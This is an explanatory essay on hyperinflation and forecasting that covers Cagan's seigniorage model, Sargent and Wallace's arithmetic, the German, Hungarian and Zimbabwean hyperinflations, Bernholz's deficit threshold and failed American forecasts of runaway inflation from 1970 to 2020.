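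Suppose, for example, that crashes happen in 10 years out of 100, and that credit grows alarmingly fast before 8 of them. It also grows that fast in 27 of the 90 years without a crash. A crash then follows rapid credit growth in 8 cases out of 35, or about 23 percent of the time. A careful forecaster who has to answer yes or no will say "no crash" every year, while an alarmist will say "crash" whenever credit grows fast.

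| | Crashes predicted | False alarms | Years called correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful forecaster | 0 of 10 | 0 | 90 of 100 |
| Alarmist | 8 of 10 | 27 | 71 of 100 |

The alarmist is wrong almost three times as often but is the only one who ever predicts a crash, so anyone who picks experts after a crash will always pick the alarmist.

Denrell and Fang tested the idea with two laboratory experiments and with forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*'s surveys of economists. Denrell (2013) described the results in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, an interview with the *Harvard Business Review*. The analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual outcomes, six in all, had the worst overall record, missing by an average of 41.5 percent, compared with 17.4 percent for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, made the most accurate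 forecast in the last survey by predicting high inflation when most others did not. He credited a visit to a jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two surveys.

The logic of the model is more convincing than the survey evidence for it. A critic on the finance blog Daily Speculations pointed out that the data cover only the three years from mid-2002 to mid-2005. There was no recession or financial crisis in that period, so "extreme" forecasts were those that were unusually high or low by the standards of quiet times.

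*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) found the same problem in a simulation that compared the best possible forecast with an "extremist" one that was always 2.5 points higher. Across all cases, the best forecast missed by 0.64 points on average and the extremist forecast by 2.51. Among only the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the extremist forecast looked better, missing by 1.16 points compared with 1.35 for the best forecast.

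Schiff fits this pattern fairly well. In 2006 and 2007 he made several extreme forecasts at once. Admirers remembered the ones about housing and American shares but forgot the ones about the dollar and the rest of the world. He kept making extreme forecasts after 2008, with much less success.

Thornton fits Denrell and Fang's result less well, because he predicted that higher interest rates would end the housing boom and that taxpayers would then have to rescue lenders. Guessing that sequence correctly is harder than guessing that prices will fall. The result is also about forecasters on average, so it cannot show that any particular person was lucky.

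The example assumes that a missed crash is no worse than a false alarm, which is often untrue. If a missed crash does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a false alarm, the alarmist's advice is better despite the lower score. A bank deciding how much capital to hold might reasonably listen to the alarmist, while someone saving for retirement could lose a great deal by staying out of the stock market for a decade. A forecast that put the chance of a crash at 23 percent would be more useful to both than either forecaster's advice.

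Like the careful forecaster in the example, the economists in the IMF study almost never predicted a recession and were right most of the time. If warning signs are unreliable, even good forecasters will miss most recessions, so the economists' failure in 2008 does not by itself show that their theories were wrong. But they also lowered their growth forecasts too slowly as bad news came in, a mistake good forecasters would have avoided. The evidence suggests that mainstream forecasters underreact to warning signs and that persistent pessimists overreact.

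*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends the fairer test of grouping forecasts by what people predicted and then checking the outcomes. In their April forecasts for the following year, the economists in the IMF study predicted a recession 13 times and were right 5 times. That 38 percent success rate is about three times the rate at which recessions occur, so their rare warnings were worth taking seriously. Nobody can yet calculate the same figure for Austrian forecasters, because the public lists leave out most of the crashes they predicted that never came.

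## How public debt and money creation can end in hyperinflation

A government can cover a deficit by borrowing or by creating money. People who expect the dollar to collapse argue that the government will run out of willing lenders and come to depend on creating money. Economists outside the Austrian school accept that this can happen, and several have worked out the conditions under which it does.

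### From deficits to the crack-up boom

In the Austrian account, the process starts when a government runs large deficits in good years as well as bad ones. Its debt grows faster than the economy, and lenders begin to doubt that the money they get back will hold its value. They demand higher interest, which adds to the next deficit. To hold interest rates down, the central bank buys government bonds with new money. When prices rise, it could stop buying and let rates go up, but then the government could not pay its interest, and firms that had survived only because of cheap credit would fail. So the central bank keeps buying, and people come to expect that it always will.

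In *Human Action* (1949), Mises described how money creation can lead to hyperinflation. At first, perhaps for many years, people think that high prices are temporary, so they put off purchases and hold extra cash, which slows the inflation. At this stage the government can still save its currency if it stops creating money. But once the public concludes that the money creation will never end, people rush to spend their money before it loses more value, even on things they don't need. Prices then rise faster than the quantity of money, which persuades still more people to spend.

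This rush is the crack-up boom, which Mises thought could turn money into "scrap paper" within weeks or even days. His examples were the paper money of the American Revolution in 1781, French revolutionary paper money in 1796 and the German mark in 1923.

The argument explains how inflation can accelerate without a matching jump in money creation. But Mises gave no level of debt, rate of money growth or number of years at which the public would lose faith, so his account can't be used to tell how close a country is to a crack-up boom. Writers for the Mises Institute disagree about the dollar. Mises Wire's *The Specter of Hyperinflation Looms over the Economy* calls it "all but inevitable" that central banks will keep creating money until a crack-up boom, but says Austrian theory cannot foresee the date. *New Entries in the History of Hyperinflation*, also in Mises Wire, says dollar hyperinflation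 "seems like a remote possibility" but deserves study.

### When deficits force money creation

Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace reached a similar conclusion about central banks in 1981 without using Austrian theory. Their paper "Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic" addressed monetarists, who held that a central bank can control inflation by controlling money growth. The paper assumes that the legislature sets deficits without regard to the central bank and that the public will hold only a limited amount of government debt. Willem Buiter's *Comment on T. J. Sargent and N. Wallace* restates their result that, under these assumptions, deficits determine inflation in the long run, even if only money growth moves prices.

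Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and does not grow. The government owes 50, pays 4 percent interest after inflation and runs a yearly deficit of 2 before interest. The central bank could cover the whole shortfall by creating money worth 4 a year, 2 for the deficit and 2 for the interest, and the debt would stay at 50. If it instead fights inflation by creating no money for ten years, the government has to borrow everything and its debt reaches 98. If lenders then refuse to hold more debt, the central bank has to create money worth about 6 every year from then on, almost half more than if it had covered the shortfall from the start.

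Tight money does not reduce inflation even in the early years of the example Sargent and Wallace called "spectacular", because people foresee the later inflation and hold less money from the start. Werning (2024) reworked the example in *Recalculating Sargent and Wallace's "Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic"* and found a version that strengthens their conclusions.

This supports the Austrian claim that a central bank cannot control inflation forever if the government never balances its budget. But Sargent and Wallace assumed that the central bank gives way to the legislature, which economists call "fiscal dominance". The arithmetic does not determine which one gives way, and if the central bank refuses to create money, the legislature must raise taxes, cut spending or default. Pamfili Antipa of the Banque de France writes that the usual trigger of hyperinflations has been a large and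 persistent gap between a state's revenue and its spending.

Jeffrey Hummel, a libertarian economist, shared the Austrian premise about deficits but expected the United States to eventually default, with bondholders losing their money and the currency surviving. In Econlib's *Why Default on U.S. Treasuries is Likely*, he noted that federal taxes had brought in no more than about 20 percent of GDP since the Korean War, however much tax rates changed, and he took this as a political limit. He also thought that creating money would raise too little to close the gap between taxes and spending.

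The arithmetic also requires the interest rate on the debt to be higher than the growth rate of the economy. If growth is two percentage points higher than the interest rate, a government can forever run a deficit of 2 percent of GDP, not counting interest, and its debt will level off at about 100 percent of GDP. *Is It Time for Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic?* (Andolfatto, 2021) built a model that reproduces Sargent and Wallace's result but also explains how low inflation, low interest rates and large deficits can exist together. *Some Not-So-Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic* (Dotsey, 1996) fitted a model to the American economy and found that debt had small effects on money and prices.

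Both results were more reassuring when they appeared than they are now. In 1996, federal debt held by the public was less than half of GDP. It now exceeds GDP, according to a budget watchdog quoted in *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year* (Rainey, 2026). Interest rates have also risen since Andolfatto wrote. Harring (2026) reports in *U.S. budget deficit swells to almost $2 trillion for fiscal 2026* that ten-year and thirty-year Treasury yields reached 24-year highs in October 2026.

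### How much a government can raise by creating money

A government that relies on money creation can cause hyperinflation, depending on how much it needs to raise. Economists call the real goods and services it buys with new money seigniorage. People who hold money bear the burden, because rising prices reduce what their money can buy. They can avoid this "inflation tax" by holding less money.

In his 1956 study, Cagan examined seven hyperinflations and found that a simple equation described people's response fairly well:

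*m* = exp(−*aπ*)

Here *m* is the real value of the money people hold, as a fraction of what they would hold if they expected stable prices, and *π* is the monthly inflation rate they expect. The parameter *a* measures how strongly they respond to that rate, and exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. If *a* is 5, people who expect inflation of 10 percent a month hold 61 percent as much money as they would if they expected stable prices. At 50 percent a month, they hold only 8 percent as much.

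If inflation is steady, people come to expect the actual rate, and the money supply has to grow at that rate too. Seigniorage is then *πm*, the rate of the tax multiplied by the amount of money people hold. A small rise in inflation collects more on each dollar but leads people to hold fewer dollars. The derivative of *π* exp(−*aπ*) is (1 − *aπ*) exp(−*aπ*), which is positive when *π* is below 1/*a* and negative above it, so seigniorage peaks at *π* = 1/*a*.

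The table assumes that *a* is 5 and that people would hold money worth 1,000 if prices were stable. The rates compound continuously, so a rate of 20 percent a month raises prices by about 22 percent in that month.

| Steady inflation, percent a month | Real value of money held | Seigniorage per month |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 779 | 39 |
| 10 | 607 | 61 |
| 20 | 368 | 74 |
| 30 | 223 | 67 |
| 50 | 82 | 41 |
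| 100 | 7 | 7 |

A government that needs to raise 50 a month by creating money could do so with inflation of either about 7 percent or about 43 percent a month. The higher rate would raise no more because people would hold much less money. In principle, public fear alone could move an economy from the lower rate to the higher one, which is close to what Mises had in mind. Michael Bruno and Stanley Fischer showed in 1990 that an economy tends towards the lower rate if people revise their expectations slowly and towards the higher rate if they revise them quickly.

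A government can raise at most 74 a month from a steady rate of inflation, but it can raise 90 for a while because people take time to adjust. As long as they expect stable prices and hold 1,000, the government has to increase the money supply by only 9 percent a month. Once they are used to 9 percent inflation, they hold only 638, and the government has to increase the money supply by 14 percent a month to buy the same goods. That raises inflation again, and people cut their holdings further.

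The next table compares a government that needs 50 with one that needs 90. In each round, people have adjusted to the previous round's inflation.

| Round | Money growth to raise 50, percent a month | Money growth to raise 90, percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 22.4 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 27.6 |
| 6 | 7.1 | 35.7 |
| 7 | 7.1 | 53.7 |
| 8 | 7.1 | 132 |

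The government that needs 90 crosses Cagan's threshold for hyperinflation in the seventh round, although it never buys more goods than in the first. A real economy would probably cross it sooner, because prices also jump whenever people cut their money holdings. If the quantity of money stayed the same, a fall from 1,000 to 638 in the money people want to hold would raise prices by 57 percent. CORE Econ's *The sky's the limit* describes the same process as a tax on a shrinking base, and Salemi calls it a "tug-of-war" between the public and the government.

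The deficit a government must cover also grows as inflation rises, because taxes lose value before they are paid. At 50 percent inflation a month, a tax bill paid two months late has lost 56 percent of its value. The economic historian Peter Bernholz found that deficits widened in high inflations for this reason (Bagus 2017, *Review of Monetary Regimes and Inflation*). A deficit that steady inflation could at first have covered can therefore become too large to cover at any steady rate.

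Cagan's estimate of *a* for Germany implies that revenue would have peaked at a steady inflation rate of about 20 percent a month, but prices there were more than quadrupling each month. The steady 20 percent rate would have brought in far more, so the German government was not choosing the rate that raised the most revenue. It behaved more like the government in the example that needs 90 and has to create money faster and faster to keep raising that amount.

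Mises had complained that mathematical economists were "at a loss" to explain why people spend money faster when its quantity grows. Cagan provided such an explanation seven years after *Human Action* appeared. In both accounts, people get rid of money because of what they expect, but Mises thought this happened suddenly, while in Cagan's equation it happens gradually. A graph in Econlib's entry on hyperinflation shows Germans reducing their real money holdings as inflation rose between 1919 and April 1923, which fits Cagan's account better. But the graph leaves out the last few months, when a panic of the kind Mises described was most likely.

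### Germany, Hungary and Zimbabwe

Hanke and Krus's 2012 table of hyperinflations has grown from 56 episodes to 71. *On Hyperinflation* (Hanke and Saade, 2025) added the latest four: two in Zambia in the 1980s, one in the African countries that use the CFA franc in 1994, and one in Belarus in 2011. An episode ends only after a full year below Cagan's threshold, as Conversable Economist's *A systematic list of hyperinflations* (2012) explains.

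Some of the newer cases are not hyperinflations in the ordinary sense. Hanke and Saade inferred inflation from exchange rates, and the CFA franc qualified because member governments halved its official value against the French franc in January 1994. But consumer prices in Senegal and Ivory Coast rose by only about a quarter to a third that year. Belarus barely passed the threshold, with inflation of 52.4 percent in a single month, far below the rates in the best-known episodes.

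| Country | Worst month | Price rise in that month | Time for prices to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | July 1946 | 42 quadrillion percent | 15 hours |
| Zimbabwe | November 2008 | 80 billion percent | 25 hours |
| Germany | October 1923 | 29,500 percent | 3.7 days |

Germany paid for the First World War mainly by borrowing. After its defeat it owed reparations in gold and foreign currency, and weak governments covered their deficits by selling Treasury bills to the central bank, the Reichsbank. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, the country's main industrial region, to enforce payment. The government supported workers there who refused to work, so its spending rose as its revenue fell. By November a dollar cost 4.2 trillion marks, according to *The Weimar Republic, Wheelbarrows of cash and The Real Causes*.

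In *Weimar Republic Hyperinflation through a Modern Monetary Theory Lens*, Armstrong and Mosler (2026) reject the usual explanation that money creation caused the inflation. They draw on Modern Monetary Theory, which emphasizes that a government cannot run out of a currency it issues. They argue that the quantity of money could determine prices only if the government controlled it, as it might under a gold standard, which the Weimar Republic did not have. In their view, the government's need for foreign currency to pay reparations drove down the mark, which made imports more expensive, and the money supply grew in response to rising prices.

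The falling mark probably did push up prices, and rising prices weakened the mark further. But without the Reichsbank's new money, the government and its suppliers could not have kept paying those prices. The inflation also stopped in November 1923, when the government stopped borrowing from the Reichsbank and issued a new currency, the Rentenmark. The Dawes Plan did not ease reparations until 1924. If reparations had been enough to keep the inflation going, the new currency should have failed too.

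Bagus, an economist of the Austrian school, reports Bernholz's view that the Rentenmark worked mainly because people believed in it. This belief reversed the loss of confidence that destroys a currency. People were willing to hold money again, so the government could create more of it for a while without driving up prices.

The Second World War destroyed much of Hungary's industry and transport, and the government then had to pay reparations and support an occupying Soviet army. Taxes covered only a small part of the government's spending, and the central bank created money for most of the rest. The resulting hyperinflation ended in August 1946, when Hungary introduced a new currency, the forint, along with tax reform and limits on lending to the government.

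Zimbabwe's government began seizing commercial farms in 2000, and farm output, exports and tax revenue fell. The government had also taken on large payments to veterans of the independence war and was fighting in the Congo. Foreign lenders had mostly withdrawn, so the central bank created money to fund the government and subsidies that the bank itself handed out. By early 2009 most people had switched to US dollars or South African rand. The government then allowed them to pay taxes in dollars, which kept their value until the government could spend them.

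Inflation wiped out the debts Germany owed in marks, but creating marks did not reduce its reparations, which it owed in gold and foreign currency. In Hungary and Zimbabwe, debt was a smaller problem than lost production, which left the government too little to tax.

### Bernholz's threshold and the American budget

Bernholz looked for a deficit level that separates hyperinflations from ordinary inflations. In all 12 hyperinflations he studied, governments covered huge deficits by creating money. The blog post *Hyperinflations Are Caused by the Financing of Huge Public Budget Deficits* (2018) quotes his conclusion that deficits of 40 percent or more of government spending "cannot be maintained". He put the limit as a share of GDP at about 30 percent. Most of these deficits came from wars, but some followed the loss of foreign aid or the election of a populist government.

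After 2008, commentators took Bernholz's finding as a warning for the United States. *US Crosses the Bernholz Line* (2010) used a looser version, in which deficits exceed a third of spending for several years. Official budget figures show how often the United States has passed these thresholds.

| Fiscal year | Receipts ($ billions) | Spending ($ billions) | Deficit ($ billions) | Deficit as share of spending | Deficit as share of GDP |
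|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 24 | 79 | 55 | 69 percent | 30 percent |
| 2009 | 2,105 | 3,518 | 1,413 | 40 percent | 10 percent |
| 2020 | 3,421 | 6,550 | 3,129 | 48 percent | 15 percent |
| 2021 | 4,046 | 6,818 | 2,772 | 41 percent | 12 percent |
| 2026 | 5,400 | 7,400 | 1,990 | 27 percent | 6 percent |

The 2026 figures come from Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026), except the share of GDP, which comes from Lawder's *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit* (2026). US deficits exceeded 40 percent of spending in 2009, 2020 and 2021 without hyperinflation. They were also above a third of spending in 2010 and 2011, so the country met the looser test for three years in a row. During the Second World War, deficits were more than half of spending for four consecutive years, and in 1943 the deficit also came close to Bernholz's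 other threshold.

A large deficit is not enough on its own to cause hyperinflation. The United States and Britain ran large deficits in the 1940s without it. Bernholz's sample left out such countries because he chose his cases by their outcome, as Bezemer did with forecasters, so it could not show that large deficits are sufficient. His evidence does support the conclusion that hyperinflation rarely happens without a huge deficit that the government covers with new money.

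Bernholz said only that such deficits "cannot be maintained", and the American ones were temporary, so they don't contradict him. But this removes most of the threshold's value as a warning, because the threshold doesn't help a forecaster who sees a deficit of 45 percent judge whether the government will reduce it.

In December 2009, Bernholz himself saw "presently no danger" of hyperinflation, though he thought inflation might well rise. He pointed out that the threshold applies to deficits that the central bank funds by creating money, not to those the government funds by selling bonds to savers. Bernholz (2009), in *How Likely Is Hyperinflation In the Future?*, expected borrowing to cover about 42 percent of federal spending that year but estimated that Fed money covered only about 13 percent. His view carries extra weight because he blamed the crisis on the Fed's low interest rates, as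 the Austrians did.

By this stricter measure, the United States came closest to Bernholz's threshold in fiscal 2020, when the Fed's holdings of Treasury bonds grew by about $2.3 trillion, equal to roughly 35 percent of federal spending. In fiscal 2021 they grew by about $1 trillion, or 15 percent of spending. During the Second World War, the Fed bought only about a tenth of the new debt. Far more people were talking about the threshold in 2009, when the country was further from it. However, the Fed bought many of the bonds in 2020 to calm a panic in the bond market.

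### Own-currency debt and the monetary base

Almost all federal debt is in dollars, so the United States does not have to sell newly created dollars to obtain foreign currency for its creditors, as Germany sold marks. This makes a German-style collapse of the exchange rate less likely. But dollar debt also gives the government a stronger temptation to inflate deliberately, since higher prices reduce the real value of what it owes.

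The Austrian argument also holds that the Fed cannot raise interest rates without bankrupting the government. Harring reports that net interest passed $1 trillion in fiscal 2026, almost a fifth of federal receipts. Federal debt held by the public is about as large as the economy, so a one-percentage-point rise in the rate on all of it would cost about 1 percent of GDP a year. The Treasury would pay the higher rate only as it replaced maturing bonds, which gives it some time to adjust. In 2022 and 2023, when the debt was nearly as large relative to GDP as it is now, the Fed still raised its rate from near zero to more than 5 percent.

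The weaker form of the claim has become more plausible. The deficit was 6.3 percent of GDP in 2024 and 5.9 percent in 2025, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025), and then rose in 2026. The government ran none of these deficits to fight a major war or a deep recession. The next emergency will therefore add to a deficit that is already large.

The monetary base was about $850 billion in August 2008, or 6 percent of GDP, and doubled within a year. In April 2026 it was $5.47 trillion, according to Convex's *Monetary Base Forecast 2026* (2026), or about 17 percent of GDP. The size of the base is a poor guide to how much seigniorage the government collects, because more than half of the base consists of bank reserves, on which the Fed now pays interest. These reserves cost the government about as much as short-term debt, so they bring in much less than banknotes do. In early 2010,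 when the base had already doubled, Econbrowser's *Inflation fears* quoted an observation that the country had the "classic ingredients" for high inflation but only benign price increases.

### Could the United States need more than the peak?

Cagan's equation gives a rough idea of what would happen if lenders stopped buying Treasury bonds and the government kept spending. Americans and foreigners hold about $2.4 trillion in US currency. If *a* were 5, as in the example, the most the government could raise by creating currency would be about $2.1 trillion a year, with inflation of 20 percent a month. The 2026 deficit was $1.99 trillion, so covering it this way would require almost that maximum.

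The government would need much less than that, because such inflation would quickly wipe out most of the real burden of its existing debt. Without the roughly $1 trillion of net interest, it would have to cover only the other $1 trillion. By the same calculation, that would require inflation of about 4 percent a month, or nearly 70 percent a year, which would be a disaster by American standards but far below hyperinflation.

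The calculation is only an illustration, since nobody knows what *a* would be for the dollar. People who can use a phone to move savings into foreign currency or shares might abandon dollars faster than Germans abandoned marks. Bernholz estimated that two-thirds of dollar bills circulated abroad, where holders might find it easiest to switch. If *a* were 12, the peak would be about $900 billion a year, too little to cover the deficit even excluding interest. The most important assumption is that Congress would do nothing while lenders refused to lend, because modest tax increases or spending cuts would keep the amount the government had to raise by creating money below the peak.

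### Moderate inflation and the debt of the 1940s

A government can also reduce the real value of its debts with inflation far below the levels in Cagan's study. If prices rise by 5 percent a year for a decade instead of 2 percent, the final payment on a ten-year bond is worth about a quarter less than its buyer expected. This works best when lenders don't expect the inflation and the debt is many years from maturity. Lenders who expect 5 percent will ask for a higher interest rate, and the Treasury has to pay that rate whenever it replaces a maturing bond.

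The first steps in the Austrian argument took place in the United States after the Second World War. From 1942 the Fed held the yield on long-term Treasury bonds at or below 2.5 percent by promising to buy them. It kept this ceiling after the war, when higher interest rates would have made the government's debt more expensive, and so gave up much of its control over money creation. Inflation reached almost 20 percent in the year to March 1947, partly because the government had lifted wartime price controls. Consumer prices rose by about a third between 1946 and 1951.

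Lenders lost heavily, but they did not flee the dollar. Debt held by the public fell from 106 percent of GDP in 1946 to about two-thirds of GDP in 1951, helped by economic growth and by budget surpluses in several of those years. With these surpluses, the government did not need growing seigniorage, so it never had to create money faster and faster. In March 1951, with prices rising quickly again during the Korean War, the Fed and the Treasury agreed to end the ceiling.

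## Forecasts of runaway inflation in the United States, 1970 to 2020

American inflation was mostly low for about fifteen years after the Fed regained control of interest rates in 1951. It began to climb in the mid-1960s, and by 1970 a few writers were warning that it would run out of control. Such warnings multiplied until the early 1980s, when inflation fell sharply. A second wave of warnings began in 2009, after the Fed had started creating bank reserves on an unprecedented scale.

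The table lists the main forecasts from both waves. Twelve-month CPI inflation peaked at 14.8 percent in March 1980 during the first wave, and at 3.9 percent in September 2011 during the second.

| Made in | Forecaster | Link to the Austrian school | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Harry Browne, investment writer | Follower | One chance in three of runaway inflation, later raised to 75 percent; no date | Inflation peaked at 14.8 percent |
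| 1976 | Irwin Schiff, insurance agent | None stated | Economic collapse by 1981, unless Americans resisted the government | Two recessions, no collapse |
| 1977 | Jerome Smith, newsletter editor | Follower | Hyperinflation by 1987, perhaps starting in 1978 | 4.4 percent in 1987 |
| 1979 | Howard Ruff, newsletter writer | None stated | A "runaway inflationary depression" under the next president | Inflation fell from 11.8 to 3.5 percent between January 1981 and January 1985 |
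| 1979 | Hans Sennholz | Economist of the school | The Fed would not stop inflation | 2.5 percent by July 1983 |
| July 1982 | Ron Paul and Lewis Lehrman | Paul was a follower | Without a gold standard, inflation above 50 percent within ten years | About 3 percent in 1992 |
| September 1982 | Murray Rothbard | Economist of the school | A return to double-digit inflation; no date | No rate above 6.3 percent through 2020 |
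| March 2009 | Robert Murphy | Economist of the school | Double-digit inflation for at least a decade | A peak of 3.9 percent |
| May 2009 | Marc Faber, investor | Often grouped with it | Hyperinflation, "100 percent sure"; no date | A peak of 3.9 percent through 2020 |
| Late 2009 | Peter Schiff, broker | Follower | Consumer prices "ballistic" by about 2012 | 1.5, 3.0 and 1.7 percent in 2010, 2011 and 2012 |
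| About 2012 | John Williams, consultant | None stated | Hyperinflation by 2014, later moved to 2015 | 0.8 percent in 2014, 0.7 percent in 2015 |
| February 2013 | Lawrence White | Economist of the school | 5 percent before 2020 and eventually 10 percent | A peak of 3.0 percent before 2020 |
| 2013 | Peter Schiff | Follower | Collapse of the dollar before 2017 | The dollar rose by more than a quarter |

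Austrian School economists made four of these thirteen forecasts, and none of the four gave a date for hyperinflation. The dated forecasts of hyperinflation or collapse came mostly from people who sold investment advice.

### Devaluation and the rise of gold

Until 1971, foreign governments could exchange dollars for gold at the US Treasury at $35 an ounce. Harry Browne argued in a 1970 bestseller that this could not last, because the government had issued too many dollars for the gold it held. The book introduced many readers to Austrian economics, according to *Harry Browne*, a biography on libertarianism.org. In a 1972 interview with Reason, *Your Money and the Next Devaluation*, Browne recalled that he had called a devaluation 90 percent certain by the end of 1971. President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold in August 1971, and in December the government agreed to raise the official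 price to $38.

This was one of the best forecasts in the record. It had a date and a probability, and readers could check the argument against the size of the gold stock. Browne also declined credit for predicting the wage and price freeze of August 1971. He told the interviewer that he had only imagined a freeze during a depression, to keep wages and prices from falling.

His forecast of runaway inflation depended much more on guessing what politicians would do. He argued that new money leads to a recession, and that the government must then either accept it or create still more money. He put the chance of runaway inflation at about one in three when he wrote the book and at 50 percent or more in 1972. By the mid-1970s, when he recorded a seminar sold as *The Harry Browne Depression-Inflation Survival Course*, he had raised it to 75 percent. That last increase had some basis in events,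 because inflation had risen from 3.4 percent in 1972 to 12.3 percent in 1974.

In 1978 Browne softened his position. *New Profits from the Monetary Crisis*, a review by Jerome Tuccille in Reason, reports that Browne still feared a collapse but now wanted readers to prepare for the possibility that it would never come. Inflation got much worse over the next two years, so his caution would have seemed badly timed in March 1980, but wise three years later.

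Irwin Schiff, the father of Peter Schiff, also made accurate forecasts at first. In 1968 he urged the Senate Banking Committee to keep the rule that required the Fed to hold gold against its banknotes. He predicted that without it inflation would soar, the government would impose price controls and devalue the dollar, and gold would rise above $100 an ounce. All of this had happened by the end of 1973. Frazier (1976) notes that the predictions came true in *Spotlight*, a profile for Reason.

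Schiff's 1976 book, *The Biggest Con*, went much further, warning of economic collapse and "national socialism" within five years unless Americans stood up to bureaucrats. Schiff counted future pensions and other promises as debt, for a total of $5 trillion, almost ten times the official figure. FEE's *A Reviewer's Notebook* (1976) endorsed his conclusion that such a debt must end in "repudiation or a ruinous inflation".

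In 1981 the country was in recession with inflation near 9 percent, but the economy had not collapsed. Schiff treated a promised pension like a bond that the Treasury had to repay on a fixed date. Congress can change the terms of a pension, as it did in 1983 when it raised the future retirement age for Social Security.

People outside the Austrian school also foresaw the inflation of the 1970s. A friend of Milton Friedman credited him at the time with correctly forecasting inflation for 1978 and 1979. Nelson (2024) cites this against a government official's 1981 testimony that nobody had predicted the double-digit rates of 1979 and 1980. Friedman tracked the growth of the money supply and rejected the Austrian theory of booms. A correct warning about inflation in those years is therefore good evidence that money mattered, but weak evidence for any idea specific to Mises.

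### Volcker's disinflation

For a while, the most extreme forecasts seemed to be coming true. The dollar was so weak in 1978 that the Treasury had to sell bonds denominated in Swiss francs, as Rickards recounts in *The Death of Money*. The price of gold rose 500 percent between 1977 and 1980.

Paul Volcker became chairman of the Fed in August 1979. That October the Fed began to restrict money growth and let interest rates rise as far as necessary to do so. The federal funds rate went above 19 percent in 1981, and unemployment reached 10.8 percent in late 1982. Inflation fell from almost 15 percent to 2.5 percent in a little over three years.

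Jerome Smith appealed most openly to Austrian theory. In *Here Comes Hyperinflation!* (Reason, 1977), he listed nine unprecedented features of the world economy, the first being that no country's currency could be exchanged for gold, and called each of them "irreversibly biased toward hyperinflation". He praised the Austrian method as the only one able to analyse a situation without precedents, but wrote that he would not attempt to apply it in so short an article.

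Smith instead extended recent trends. Interest on the federal debt had doubled in four years, to about $41 billion. He expected it to double again within two years and once more in about another year, after which he thought only hyperinflation could pay the bill. Each of the next two doublings took four years or more, even though interest rates reached record highs in the meantime. Smith had admitted that he might be "way off" on the timing.

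Hans Sennholz, an economist who had studied under Mises, made a much better forecast of the debt. In 1972, when the federal government owed less than $450 billion, he projected that it would owe $4 trillion by 1993. The actual figure was $4.411 trillion, according to an editor's note to Sennholz (2005), *The Many Evils of Inflation*.

Sennholz was wrong about how the debt would affect prices. The debt grew about tenfold over the two decades of his projection, as he had expected, but inflation in 1993 was below 3 percent. His book *Age of Inflation* came out in 1979, the year Volcker became Fed chairman. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) summarises the book as arguing that the Fed "cannot and will not stop inflation" because its design makes it inflate. Even an exact forecast of the debt would not have been enough to predict inflation, which also depended on what the Fed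 did.

Howard Ruff's newsletter had 115,000 subscribers by the time of Reason's *Interview with Howard Ruff* in October 1979. He had minored in economics and returned to the subject after going bankrupt in 1968. His bestseller *How to Prosper During the Coming Bad Years* gave odds of 70 to 30 that the next recession would turn into an inflationary depression. By the time of the interview, he gave odds of 60 to 40 in favour of one more recovery, after which he expected inflation to get "out of hand".

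The interviewer asked why the United States could not live with inflation of 30 to 50 percent, as several Latin American countries had. Ruff answered that richer countries had bailed them out, and that nobody could bail out a dominant power. His argument was never tested, because U.S. inflation did not reach even half of those rates. In 1981 he published *Survive and Win in the Inflationary Eighties*. Tobias (1997) remarks in *Dusting Off the Books* that the 1980s were perhaps the most disinflationary decade of all.

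Ron Paul and the businessman Lewis Lehrman gave the most precise numbers. Both sat on the US Gold Commission, which had rejected a return to the gold standard, and in July 1982 they signed a dissenting report, *The Case for Gold*. The Mises Institute's 2007 edition thanks Rothbard and others for helping to research, draft and edit the report.

The report expected the prime rate, which banks charge their best business customers, to reach perhaps 25 percent within a year and later 30 percent. It also predicted that if the country stayed off the gold standard, the media would be cheering in ten years when inflation fell below 50 percent. In the foreword, Paul wrote that Americans did not yet have the problem Germans had faced in 1923, "but in 1986 we may".

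Congress did not adopt a gold standard, so the condition for the forecast was met. A year later the prime rate was 10.5 percent. Consumer prices rose by about 44 percent over the next ten years, less than the report's forecast for a single year. By December, inflation had returned to 4.5 percent, which the report had said Americans in 1982 would regard as "nirvana".

Paul and Lehrman's forecast for savings institutions was more accurate. They warned of the largest wave of savings institution failures in American history and of government rescues costing tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The collapse of these institutions later cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

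Their reasoning about inflation was also better than their numbers. They thought that once people expected rising prices, prices would outrun the money supply, businesses would complain of a shortage of money, and the central bank would create more to catch up. The German central bank had done that in the early 1920s. Their American example was Walter Heller, once President Kennedy's chief economic adviser, who in 1974 had urged the Fed to let the money supply catch up with prices. The danger was real, but it depended on the Fed following Heller's advice. By July 1982 the Fed had been doing the opposite for almost three years.

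Rothbard made the same misjudgement two months later in a new introduction to *America's Great Depression*, which Mises Wiki's *Call to Action/Austrian predictions* (2012) quotes. He thought the government could choose between a depression like 1929's and a huge inflationary rescue of debtors. He was sure it would choose the rescue, which would bring back "double-digit and perhaps higher inflation", push up interest rates and prevent a recovery.

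In the same introduction, Rothbard wrote that the only way out was to "slam on the brakes", and that the recession would then be sharp but short. He saw no sign of this, even though inflation had already dropped to 5 percent and one worker in ten was unemployed. He thought the public would believe in a change of policy only if the government restored the gold standard or abolished the Fed. A contributor to the wiki who admires Rothbard concluded that Volcker had slammed on the brakes and Rothbard had missed it.

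Rothbard later mocked economists for such failed forecasts. In *Economists, using charts or high-speed computer models, can accurately forecast the future*, whose title states the myth he wanted to refute, he complained that no economist had predicted the strength of the 1983 boom, although he had predicted in his own introduction that there would be no recovery.

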